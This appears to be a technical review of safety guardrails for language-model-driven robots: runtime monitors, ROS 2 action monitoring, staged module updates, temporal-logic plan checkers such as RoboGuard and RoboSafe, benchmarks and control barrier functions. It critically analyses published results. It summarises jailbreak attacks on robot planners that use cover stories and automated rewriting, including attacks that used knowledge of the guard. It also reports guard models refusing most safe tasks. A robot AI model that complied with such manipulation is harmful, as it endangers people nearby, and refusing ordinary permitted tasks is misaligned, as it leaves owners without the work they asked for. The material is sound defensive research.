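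| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Static rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each module | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
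| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

"Unsafe continuation" is the share of runtime violations after which the robot carried on. The three methods that intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions share the same admission and rule checks, so their identical scores are expected. Static rules did worse because they missed violations that depend on context, such as a missing human approval.

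The zero detection scores for AutoRT and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check plans before a robot acts, were also inevitable, because the versions in this experiment have no runtime monitor. The paper reports an effect size of 43 for the difference in detection, on a scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Comparing a method that has a component with one that lacks it can easily produce such a number, even if the component is mediocre. Qin and colleagues defend the design on the ground that all six methods faced the same violations, which isolates the effect of monitoring and recovery. That is fair, but a comparison with the checks inside each module is more informative, since those checks did detect some violations.

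### How 17 unauthorised actions passed a complete check

The full framework blocked 490 of the 507 unauthorised requests and let 17 through. The same paper contains a proof that no request can bypass the checks. The proof is compatible with the 17 errors because those requests went through the checks and were wrongly allowed.

The proof assumes that the robot's controllers accept commands only from the supervising layer, and that this layer forwards a request only if admission has accepted it and the rule check has returned "allow" or "modify". Any request that reaches the controllers must then have passed both checks. The 17 unauthorised requests also passed both, in error. The paper's example of such an error is a registered module that the planner calls outside its permitted environment. In Anderson's terms, the proof covers the requirement that the system always invoke the mechanism.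 It doesn't show that the rules are right, and the paper assumes that they have no contradictions and cover every module and environment.

On a real robot, the assumption that every command passes through the supervising layer needs the most work, because ROS 2's access control is off by default. Qin and colleagues audited 240,000 decision logs and found no request that had skipped a check. But the supervising layer produced these logs, so they would probably not record a command that bypassed it.

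The framework also rejected no legitimate requests. The authors attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in real deployments, where the boundary is less clear.

### What the watcher's detection rate measures

The watcher in these trials did not interpret camera images or force readings. When a violation occurred, the program made a random draw, and the watcher "detected" the violation with a probability that the authors had set. This probability, which they call sensitivity, depended on the environment profile, a named group of rules for one kind of deployment. The four profiles had sensitivities from 0.3 for a relaxed simulation to 0.9 for a workspace shared with people. The paper derives the expected detection rate as

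$$\text{detection rate} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of trials in profile $i$ and $s_i$ is that profile's sensitivity. With four equally common profiles, this gives 60%. The measured 61.3% is therefore a setting that the authors chose, read back with a little noise, and it cannot predict how often a real sensor would notice a violation.

The paper attributes the extra 1.3 points to repeated chances at detection, since a violation that the watcher misses at one step may still be present at the next. If detections at each step are independent and the sensitivity is $s$, the probability of detection within $k$ steps is $1-(1-s)^k$, so even a sensitivity of 0.3 gives 83% after five steps. But a real detector's misses are rarely independent. A camera that cannot see a person behind the open fridge door will probably miss that person in the next frame too.

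Qin and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is circular. They respond with an experiment in which they gave all profiles the same sensitivity and raised it from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. Both figures improve as sensitivity rises, although Qin and colleagues describe this as a genuine trade-off. A sensitive detector raises false alarms, which would make the robot stop when nothing is wrong. They give this as their reason for using low sensitivity in permissive environments. However, they do not report a false alarm rate for the experiment, so the published figures give an operator no reason to choose a sensitivity below the maximum.

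The watcher detected 24.8% of the violations in which a person came close, its lowest rate for any type of violation. It responded to people only when sensitivity exceeded 0.7, which happened only in the human-shared profile. According to the paper, this profile made up roughly a third of the trials, though an even draw from four profiles would make it a quarter. If it was a quarter, the watcher must have detected nearly everyone who came close in that profile, since it detected nobody in the others.

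The paper calls this a calibration problem and suggests raising the sensitivity when the robot expects people nearby. That would not help in the empty kitchen, because the choice of profile depends on a guess about deployment conditions. An operator who expects no one there may well choose a profile that ignores people, and the monitor will then fail to react to the first person who walks in.

The way the simulation counted these cases also seems to understate the full framework's rate of unsafe continuation. For each of the other five methods, the shares of detected violations and unsafe continuations add up to 100%. For the full framework they add up to 83.5%, so about one violation in six counted as neither. In the sensitivity experiment, the two shares add up to 79.6% at every reported setting up to 0.6, where the watcher ignores people, and to 96.4% at 0.8, where it responds to them.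 The 16.8-point difference almost exactly matches the share of violations that involved a person. Apparently, when the robot's profile was set to ignore a person, the simulation did not count continued movement near that person as unsafe continuation. If every undetected violation counted, the rate of unsafe continuation would be 38.7% instead of 22.2%.

The watcher took an average of 0.26 microseconds per step, but this covers only comparing a few values in memory. Qin and colleagues estimate that ROS 2 communication would add 100 to 500 microseconds per service call. A real system would also need time to recognise the person.

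### Recovery and human approval

The 90.7% recovery rate covers only failures that the system already knows about, not everything that went wrong. Recovery stayed at 90.5% even when the watcher's sensitivity was zero and it detected no violations, so the recovery experiment must have passed failures directly to the recovery manager.

Rollback to an earlier safe state succeeded in only 53.3% of cases. Some modules, such as one that inspects an area, have nothing to reverse. For the others, the simulation gave each attempt an 88 to 92% chance of success. According to the paper, a physical arm often cannot return to a safe position after a failure. Recovery in the kitchen would depend on contact forces, what the gripper is holding and where the person is standing.

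The program also simulated human approval, generating it at random when a medium-risk or high-risk action near people required it. The framework blocked every unapproved request, while a version without the approval gate let them all through. These results confirm that the gate works as programmed, but they don't show whether a busy supervisor would make good decisions. The authors say that testing this requires a study with real users.

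### Following a long-running goal in ROS 2

A monitor on a real robot has to track which actions are running and be able to stop them. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents a tool that does this for ROS 2 actions, such as driving to a destination or following an arm trajectory. A program called the client sends a goal to an action server, which accepts or rejects it. While the server works on the goal, it can publish feedback, such as the distance remaining. The client can request the final result or ask the server to cancel. An accepted goal ends in success, an abort or a cancellation.

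ROS 2 carries an action's messages over three services and two topics, which an ordinary monitor treats as five unrelated streams. ROSMonitoring links the messages for each goal by the goal's unique identifier and keeps a record of the goals that servers have accepted. It passes each message to a separate program, the oracle, which holds the rules and returns a verdict.

The monitor's response has to suit the stage the action has reached. For example, if the monitor withholds a server's acceptance message, the robot still starts moving, but the client gets no notice that it has.

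| Message that breaks a rule | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Request for a new goal | Rejects it without contacting the server |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Asks the server to cancel, and tells the client that the goal was rejected |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message |
| Final result | Reports the goal to the client as aborted |
| Client's request to cancel | Withholds the request and returns a rejection |

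The last row shows that a badly written rule could prevent a client from stopping the robot, which is a good reason to keep the emergency stop on a separate path.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando demonstrated the tool on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Separate software packages controlled driving and arm motion, and neither knew whether the other's current activity made its own unsafe. The researchers added three rules. The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded in one of two compact positions, and while it is driving, the monitor must reject new arm movements and new requests to open the gripper. In temporal logic, the rule about arm movements is

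$$\mathbf{G}(\text{arm request} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{navigation active})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". Navigation counts as active from the moment the server accepts the goal until it reports that the goal has ended, which is why the monitor has to follow the whole action.

In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box towards a point five metres away. After two metres, a program sent the gripper a request to open. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but with it the gripper stayed closed and the robot continued to its destination. In the other scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement during driving, again without interrupting the drive. The researchers did not change the driving software, the arm software or the controllers.

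These scenarios show that a rule can depend on an action that is already running, but in both the monitor only rejected a new request and never had to stop a motion in progress. The authors leave tests of cancellation, late feedback and simultaneous goals to future work. The rules can also let the robot start driving while its arm unfolds. If the arm accepts a movement just before a driving request arrives, it may still be folded when the monitor checks it. The authors acknowledge the general problem that an action can satisfy the rules at its start and violate them later, and they propose to study monitors that predict such violations.

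The same mechanism could in principle handle the person in the kitchen. The oracle would need data from a person detector and a rule against continuing a grasp while someone is within reach. If someone came within reach, the next feedback message from the grasp would break the rule, and the monitor would send the server a cancellation request. The arm would keep moving until the detector had recognised the person, the feedback had arrived, the oracle had replied and the server had acted on the request. All of this time counts towards the reaction delay in the stopping distance. If the server sends feedback once a second, waiting for the next message could alone take most of a second.

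The researchers measured the delay added by the monitor using very short actions that computed Fibonacci numbers. Monitoring made these actions slower by a median factor of 6.5. It added about 5 milliseconds to an action that returned two numbers and 17 milliseconds to one that returned 20 and sent more feedback. Neither delay would matter much for a drive lasting half a minute, but the delay grows with the number and size of the messages. The oracle in this test approved everything without evaluating any rules. All messages to the oracle share one connection, so messages about one goal can delay those about another. The test did not measure this effect because the client sent its goals one at a time.

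### Why an updated module needs a new check

A module's approval also depends on how it behaves, and an update can change its behaviour without changing its name or permissions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new grasping module that succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and omits a check that the gripper is aligned with the object. The force is still below the hard limit and the alignment check was optional, so each grasp passes the runtime's rules. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback routine becomes unreliable because it depended on the alignment check.

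The paper proposes four comparisons between the new version and the old one:

- **Interface:** can the planner and the runtime still call the module in the same way?
- **Rules:** does the existing rule set cover everything that the new version can do?
- **Behaviour:** have success, duration, retries, violations or anomalies changed in recorded runs?
- **Recovery:** can the system still detect a failure, stop safely and return to the old version?

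A version that passes the initial comparisons goes through tests with added noise and delays. It then runs in shadow mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but does not control the robot. Because two versions cannot drive one arm at the same time, the new one acts in a parallel simulator. The system activates the new version only if the results meet the requirements of the environment profile. It keeps monitoring the new version afterwards so that it can restore the old one if necessary.

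Qin and colleagues tested this process on simulated modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. The initial screening blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The six it missed had changed by slightly less than the thresholds, and the authors report that shadow mode or later monitoring caught them. Shadow mode caught 40% of the regressions found before activation, including every case of unstable retries, which the isolated tests had missed.

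In a longer comparison, the system went through six rounds of updates in each of 15 repetitions. In the final round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% when the system installed every new version immediately and zero when it used the staged process (p = 0.003). Average task success was 72.9% with immediate installation and 67.4% with the staged process, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.094).

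On average, the staged process kept only about a quarter of the benefit of immediate installation, although the paper concludes that it preserves most of the benefit of updating. A system that never updated its modules succeeded in 65.5% of tasks. Immediate installation raised this by 7.4 percentage points and the staged process by 1.9. This may be because the staged process rejects many good versions. In another experiment, across three environment profiles, it blocked all faulty versions but apparently also rejected 54 to 64% of the good ones. The paper labels this figure the "false accept rate", which cannot be right if no faulty version got through, and its explanation refers to the rejection of good versions.

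The researchers planted the faults themselves, and most matched one of the four comparisons, which makes them easier to detect than an unexpected side effect of retraining. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm would have to move back to a safe position. Even with instant restoration, only about 80% of rollbacks succeeded.

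Both of the group's papers assume that the robot's abilities come in separate modules. A control policy that turns images directly into continuous motion may have no separate grasp call to admit or modify, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* suggests limiting the hand's speed and workspace instead. *Governed Capability Evolution* proposes treating each new version of the trained model as one large module. A single VLA model may do the grasping, pouring and handing over, so retraining it to grasp better can change how it pours. The comparison with the old version then has to cover every task the robot is allowed to perform, including those the developers never meant to change.

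## Checking plans against written safety rules

A permission layer that allows `pick` and `goto` can still let a robot carry a knife up to someone at the kitchen table. An engineer can write a rule against this in one sentence: "do not carry a sharp object towards a person". To check a plan against that rule, a program needs to know which objects are sharp, where the people are and which steps count as carrying.

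One solution is to have a language model both interpret the rules and judge the plan. *AutoRT* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a system that collected training data with more than 20 robots in several buildings. A vision-language model interpreted the scene around each robot, and a language model proposed tasks for it. The robots recorded 77,000 episodes, some of them under human remote control. Nobody could vet the proposals in advance, so DeepMind wrote a "Robot Constitution" with guardrails inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, according to techyes' *Google wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’*. A constitution is quick to write and can apply to objects its writers never thought of. But because one model does both steps, an engineer can't test them separately. Later systems use a model to interpret the rules and a program to give the verdict.

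### One rule and a five-step plan

Suppose a one-armed robot is in a kitchen with a knife on the counter and a woman sitting at the table. Someone tells it to put the knife in the drawer and check whether there is a cup on the table.

The checker first has to ground the rule, which means linking its words to entries in the robot's map of the room. "Sharp object" becomes `knife`. The woman is at the table, so "towards a person" becomes the call `goto(table)`. "Carry" covers the time between `pick(knife)` and `place(knife)`.

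These calls serve as predicates, statements that are either true or false at each step of the plan. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines them with "not" (¬), "implies" (⇒) and a few operators for time. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", as in the earlier rule about arm movements during driving. $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later step", and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The formula $p\ \mathbf{U}\ q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ happens, and that $q$ does happen. The knife rule needs only $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{U}$:

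$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pick(knife)} \Rightarrow (\neg\,\text{goto(table)}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{place(knife)})\big)$$

A safety rule might require a robot that picks up the knife to put it down before going to the table. Once the rule is written as a formula, a program converts it into an automaton, a machine with a few states, and runs the plan through it to check whether the plan follows the rule.

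| Step | Planner's call | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(counter)` | No knife in hand |
| 2 | `pick(knife)` | Carrying the knife, table forbidden |
| 3 | `goto(table)` | Rule broken |
| 4 | `goto(drawer)` | Rule broken |
| 5 | `place(knife)` | Rule broken |

The plan fails at step 3. The checker can block it and have the planner generate another. Safety Chip, one of the systems in the survey by Qin and colleagues, does this. The checker could instead repair the plan by moving the visit to the table to the end, so that the robot makes the same five calls in an order that passes. A plan that stopped after step 2 would also fail, because $\mathbf{U}$ requires the robot to put the knife down eventually.

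The formula is narrower than the sentence it came from. It forbids the table as a destination but allows a route to the drawer that passes right behind the woman's chair. If she gets up and walks to the drawer, the formula still restricts the table she left, not the drawer, until the checker grounds the rule again.

A perception error does more damage. If the camera software labels the knife "utensil", the checker finds no sharp object and writes no formula about it. The original plan passes, the robot carries the knife to the table, and the log records a completed check with no violation. The designer could prevent this by treating every utensil as sharp, but that would also stop the robot from bringing anyone a spoon.

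### RoboGuard: a separate model writes the formulas

Writing such formulas by hand for every room is impractical. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes them. Before deployment, the designer supplies safety rules in ordinary language and a description of the robot's functions. As the robot works, it builds a map as a graph whose nodes are objects and regions. The edges show how regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object.

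RoboGuard gives this map to what its developers call the root-of-trust model. The model takes the rules one at a time, reasons in writing about what each requires in this place, and expresses the result in LTL. RoboGuard joins the formulas into one:

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \cdots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

The root-of-trust model never receives the user's instruction, so it isn't exposed to any cover story that may lead the planner to treat driving into somebody as acceptable.

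The second stage uses no language model. It turns $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, as in the table above. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise RoboGuard returns $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ in place of the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as following the user's wishes as far as the rules allow, but the algorithm they print accepts or rejects the plan as a whole. It doesn't search for a permissible order of the same steps, so it would discard the knife plan instead of repairing it.

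They prove that the output satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ whatever the planner proposes, and point out that safety then depends on whether $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ matches what the designer meant.

### What the RoboGuard tests measured

The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and driving into a person. The researchers tried ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per method. Some requests were plain, while others disguised or excused their purpose, using either a fixed cover story or a program that kept rewriting the request to get the planner to comply. RoboGuard had three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

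| Type of request | Harmful plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed cover story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated rewriting | 92.3% | 2.3% |

When the rewriting program also had access to RoboGuard's decisions, 2.5% of harmful plans went through. When it had access to the map and the formulas as well, 5.2% did. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 manipulated requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

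The logical stage enforces whatever formulas it receives, so every failure came from the formulas. The root-of-trust model sometimes missed rules about timing or failed to recognise less obvious dangers, such as a hammer's use as a weapon. Removing the model's written reasoning in the office-building tests raised the share of harmful plans executed from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random.

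These results are strong evidence that RoboGuard resists manipulation. They are weaker evidence that it would help in the kitchen, where the instruction is innocent and the planner overlooks a hazard. The planner and the guard both ran on GPT-4o and used the same map, so a knife labelled "utensil" on that map would mislead both. Hiding the instruction from the guard also doesn't help if GPT-4o fails to recognise an object as dangerous, because the planner will then use the object and the guard will leave it out of the formulas.

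RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks, which included inspecting a plant and finding a place to sit. But there were only ten, and none came close to breaking a rule, so they are a poor test of whether RoboGuard refuses safe tasks too often.

### Why the setting matters

In the *Science Robotics* paper *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), several of whom developed RoboGuard, argue that AI-enabled robots need layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick these robots into unsafe actions. A limit on motion alone can't take context into account, and the same positions and speeds may be safe in one setting and harmful in another. For example, a robot that drives to a doorway and stops is just parking if the corridor is empty, but it is blocking an escape route if the building is on fire.

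Context can also loosen a rule, not just tighten it. In another experiment, Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard different rules for different jobs. A disaster-response robot has to find and examine victims, so they dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. A robot inspecting a construction site could enter hazardous areas but had to respect privacy and avoid harming people. RoboGuard let through only one harmful plan across the two settings, and changing jobs required just a new list of rules.

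This flexibility means that a user can try to get a normally forbidden action approved by inventing an emergency that would justify it. RoboGuard avoids this problem by taking context only from the designer and the robot's map. As a result, even a true explanation from the user can't change its decision.

### RoboSafe: looking ahead and looking back

Some hazards depend on the state of an appliance or on an action the robot has failed to take. *RoboSafe* (2025), a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the example of a microwave, which is safe to turn on with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork. Its guard checks each action before it runs, without using the planner's internal workings.

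In the look-ahead step, a vision-language model first lists the visible objects, their states and properties such as sharpness. The guard then retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier safe and risky actions. The model reasons about the proposed action and writes executable predicates, which are short Python conditions that test, for instance, whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. If any predicate indicates a risk, the guard blocks the action.

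For the look back, the model derives rules about order from the instruction at the start of the task. There are three types:

- **Prerequisite:** the robot must take the fork out before it turns on the microwave.
- **Obligation:** after turning on the stove, it must turn it off within a set number of steps.
- **Adjacency:** one action must follow another immediately.

The guard compares these rules with a record of recent actions. If the robot has left the stove on too long, the guard inserts the action that turns it off and lets the original plan continue. In LTL, this rule would be written as $\mathbf{G}(\text{stove on} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stove off})$ with a deadline added. The deadline is measured in steps, and two steps might take ten seconds or ten minutes.

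RoboSafe's developers tested it in a household simulator with three planning methods, all using GPT-4o. They compared it with four other guards on harmful instructions, safe instructions and long tasks in which the order of actions mattered. The table gives averages over the three planning methods.

| Guard | How it works | Harmful tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
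|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| Poex | Safety rules in the planner's prompt | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | Hand-written rules that a program checks | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | Risk assessment designed for software agents | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| ThinkSafe | A model judges each action | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | A model writes predicates that a program checks | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

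The paper's main claim is that RoboSafe reduces risk by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives. That figure matches the relative drop from ThinkSafe's 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%, which is less than three percentage points. RoboSafe has a much larger advantage on safe tasks, at 89% against 24%. On long tasks, it more than tripled the share of safe plans, but almost two-thirds of those tasks still had no safe plan.

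The developers seem to have chosen the guard's model and one of its settings using the test results they report, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. The eight examples initially stored in the guard's memory came from the training part of the same benchmark, so the tests don't show how well RoboSafe would work in an unfamiliar workplace. The researchers also tried two tasks on a real robot arm, one with a swinging knife and one with a falling wooden block, and the guard stopped both.

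RoboSafe also resisted manipulated instructions, with 5.2% of harmful tasks carried out. Its developers attribute this to reasoning from observations that don't depend on the manipulated prompt. But the guard is only partly independent of the prompt, because it uses the instruction to search its memory and to derive its rules about the order of actions. This makes it less isolated from the user than RoboGuard.

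The guard has a better chance of noticing the mislabelled knife because its vision-language model examines the image itself and, in these tests, came from a different company than the planner's model. But its memory can preserve mistakes, since the guard saves new predicates if they run without a software error, even if they are wrong.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests and the 2026 models

Google DeepMind relies more on the planner's own judgement. It uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints of working around people, and tests it with the ASIMOV series of benchmarks. The first benchmark, released with *Gemini Robotics* (2025), scored models on whether they agreed with people about what was safe. A companion paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), continued AutoRT's approach by generating constitutions from data.

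In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0. They used injury reports and operating limits to generate images and videos of situations that turn from safe to unsafe, and tested whether models recognised the danger and intervened. They also trained models to reason about a particular robot's physical limits when an operator states them in the prompt. People can read this reasoning, but the same model still both makes the plan and checks it.

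Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements aren't enough to show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark includes 540 tasks that run over a longer period.

The newest DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how a planner behaves while directing a robot. DeepMind released it on 30 July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models, which include the planner ER 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner should refuse tasks that violate operating constraints and trigger a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person is too close. It should also keep the VLA model from attempting tasks that are infeasible or unlike those it was trained on, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

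DeepMind's launch material gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, as Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, notes in a blog post for a software vendor. She does transcribe the results of two other safety tests from DeepMind's chart:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
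| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

These are the developer's own measurements, and they don't separate missed people from false alarms. ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, so both scores roughly doubled within months.

The planner's decisions reach the motors through function calls. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ER 2 can trigger a safety function that stops the robot when somebody comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. In the model card for its on-device VLA model, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends three layers: a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

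A stop that waits for the planner may come late. According to Utomo, the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, and a person walking normally covers more than a metre in that time. DeepMind doesn't present the feature as a certified safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

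### Rules checked by a model and rules checked by logic

Hand-written rules cover only the hazards their writers anticipated. AgentSpec's rules interfered little with safe tasks, but they let two-thirds of harmful tasks go ahead. This was partly due to the particular rules tested, and a longer list would have caught more. A model can recognise hazards that nobody listed, as ThinkSafe did, but ThinkSafe also blocked most ordinary tasks.

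The acceptable refusal rate depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a household robot gets 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, and the averages from the RoboSafe tests hold. RoboSafe would then prevent about nine harmless tasks for each harmful one, and ThinkSafe about 94. An owner would probably switch ThinkSafe off within days.

A language model adds little to the check when a rule sets a numerical limit. If a robot must stay 1 metre away from people, a program should compare the robot's measured distance from them with that limit. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, contrasts these models with a state machine, which either permits an action or blocks it. A language model may refuse a safe action out of caution or carry out an action with too small a margin.

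RoboGuard and RoboSafe combine the approaches, but they rely on a model to write the logical formulas correctly. The program applies each formula consistently and leaves a record that an engineer can read, but it can't supply a formula the model left out. Using a different model for the guard and giving it its own view of the scene would reduce the errors it shares with the planner, though not eliminate them.

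The model also causes most of the delay. RoboSafe reports 0.15 seconds per action, compared with 0.13 without a guard, but it defines this as verification and execution time. That probably leaves out most of the time the vision-language model needs to inspect the scene and write the predicates, since ROSClaw's model took about 0.4 seconds just to describe an image. RoboGuard makes one model query of about 4,300 tokens per check, and its developers don't report how long that takes. If someone walks into the kitchen, the old plan stays approved until the model has written a new formula. Until then, only the geometric limits on the arm's motion keep the knife away from that person.

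## Filtering motion commands with control barrier functions

A language model is too slow to judge every motion command, but a short calculation is fast enough if the rule concerns only how close the robot's hand is to something it must not touch and how fast it is approaching. Control barrier functions turn such a rule into an action filter with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the distances the filter receives, which for a robot in a kitchen usually come from cameras.

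### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Suppose a robot's hand is moving in a straight line towards a vase. Let $h$ be the safety margin, which here is the distance in metres between the hand and the vase. In general, $h$ can be any smoothly varying quantity that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is the set of states in which $h$ is at least zero.

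One way to keep the hand safe would be to forbid $h$ from ever falling, but then the hand could never approach anything. Another would be to intervene only at the edge, where $h = 0$. The hand could then arrive at full speed and would have to stop instantly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proposed a condition between these extremes and demonstrated it on cars that keep their distance and stay in their lane. In its simplest form, it is

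$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may fall, but no faster than $\alpha$ times its present size. For the hand and the vase, this amounts to a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance.

Take $\alpha = 10$ per second and a control policy that keeps commanding an approach at 0.5 m/s, starting 0.10 m from the vase.

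| Time | Margin | Permitted approach speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.10 s | 0.05 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.19 s | 0.02 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.26 s | 0.01 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The filter passes the nominal action unchanged until the margin falls to 5 cm. Below that, it reduces the action more as the margin shrinks, and at 2 cm the hand moves at less than half the commanded speed.

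The choice of $\alpha$ determines how late the filter acts. With $\alpha = 2$, it would start slowing the same hand 25 cm from the vase, which would make reaching into a crowded cupboard tedious. With $\alpha = 20$, it would wait until the hand was 2.5 cm away, but the hand would then have to brake harder. In the original example, the hand has to decelerate at 5 m/s² when the filter first acts, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles that figure. If the motors can't brake that hard, the real hand will be closer to the vase than the calculation assumes.

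### Why the margin never reaches zero

The hand slows as it gets closer, so each further centimetre takes longer than the one before. To see that it never arrives, multiply the margin by $e^{\alpha t}$ and calculate how the product changes over time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right) \ge 0$$

The condition makes the bracket at least zero, so the product can never fall below its starting value $h(0)$. Dividing by $e^{\alpha t}$ gives

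$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but stays positive, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays inside it. Ames and colleagues call this property forward invariance. If an error has already put the robot outside the set, $h$ is negative and $-\alpha h$ is positive, so the same condition requires the margin to grow and the filter pushes the hand back towards the safe set.

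The proof treats time as continuous, whereas a real controller holds each command for a short interval. At 20 Hz the interval is 0.05 s. With $\alpha = 10$, the margin can then fall by at most $10 \times 0.05$, or half, in each step. It still never reaches zero. With $\alpha = 30$, the permitted fall would be one and a half times the margin, and the hand could hit the vase within a single step. Filters designed for discrete steps avoid this by stating the condition as

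$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\, h_k$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The example at 20 Hz corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$.

### The nearest permitted command

A real hand moves in three dimensions, and many different commands satisfy the condition. Standing still always satisfies it when the obstacle is stationary, but a robot that stands still does no work. The filter therefore looks for the permitted command closest to the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$. For a hand that moves at the commanded velocity $u$, this means solving

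$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot u \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

where $x$ is the robot's state and $\nabla h$ is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. The product $\nabla h \cdot u$ is the rate at which the command would change the margin. Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared quantity under constraints that are linear in $u$. If any command satisfies the constraints, such a program has exactly one best answer, and standard software finds it quickly.

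A single constraint is simple enough to solve without software. Suppose the hand is 2 cm from the vase, where the permitted approach speed is 0.2 m/s, and the control policy commands 0.3 m/s towards the vase and 0.4 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the hand slides past the vase instead of stopping. If the commanded approach speed had been within the limit, the filter would not have changed the command.

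Ames and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and performance as a soft one, so the program relaxes the performance constraint when the two conflict. Training a robot with collision penalties doesn't give safety this priority, because a large enough reward for finishing the task can outweigh a penalty.

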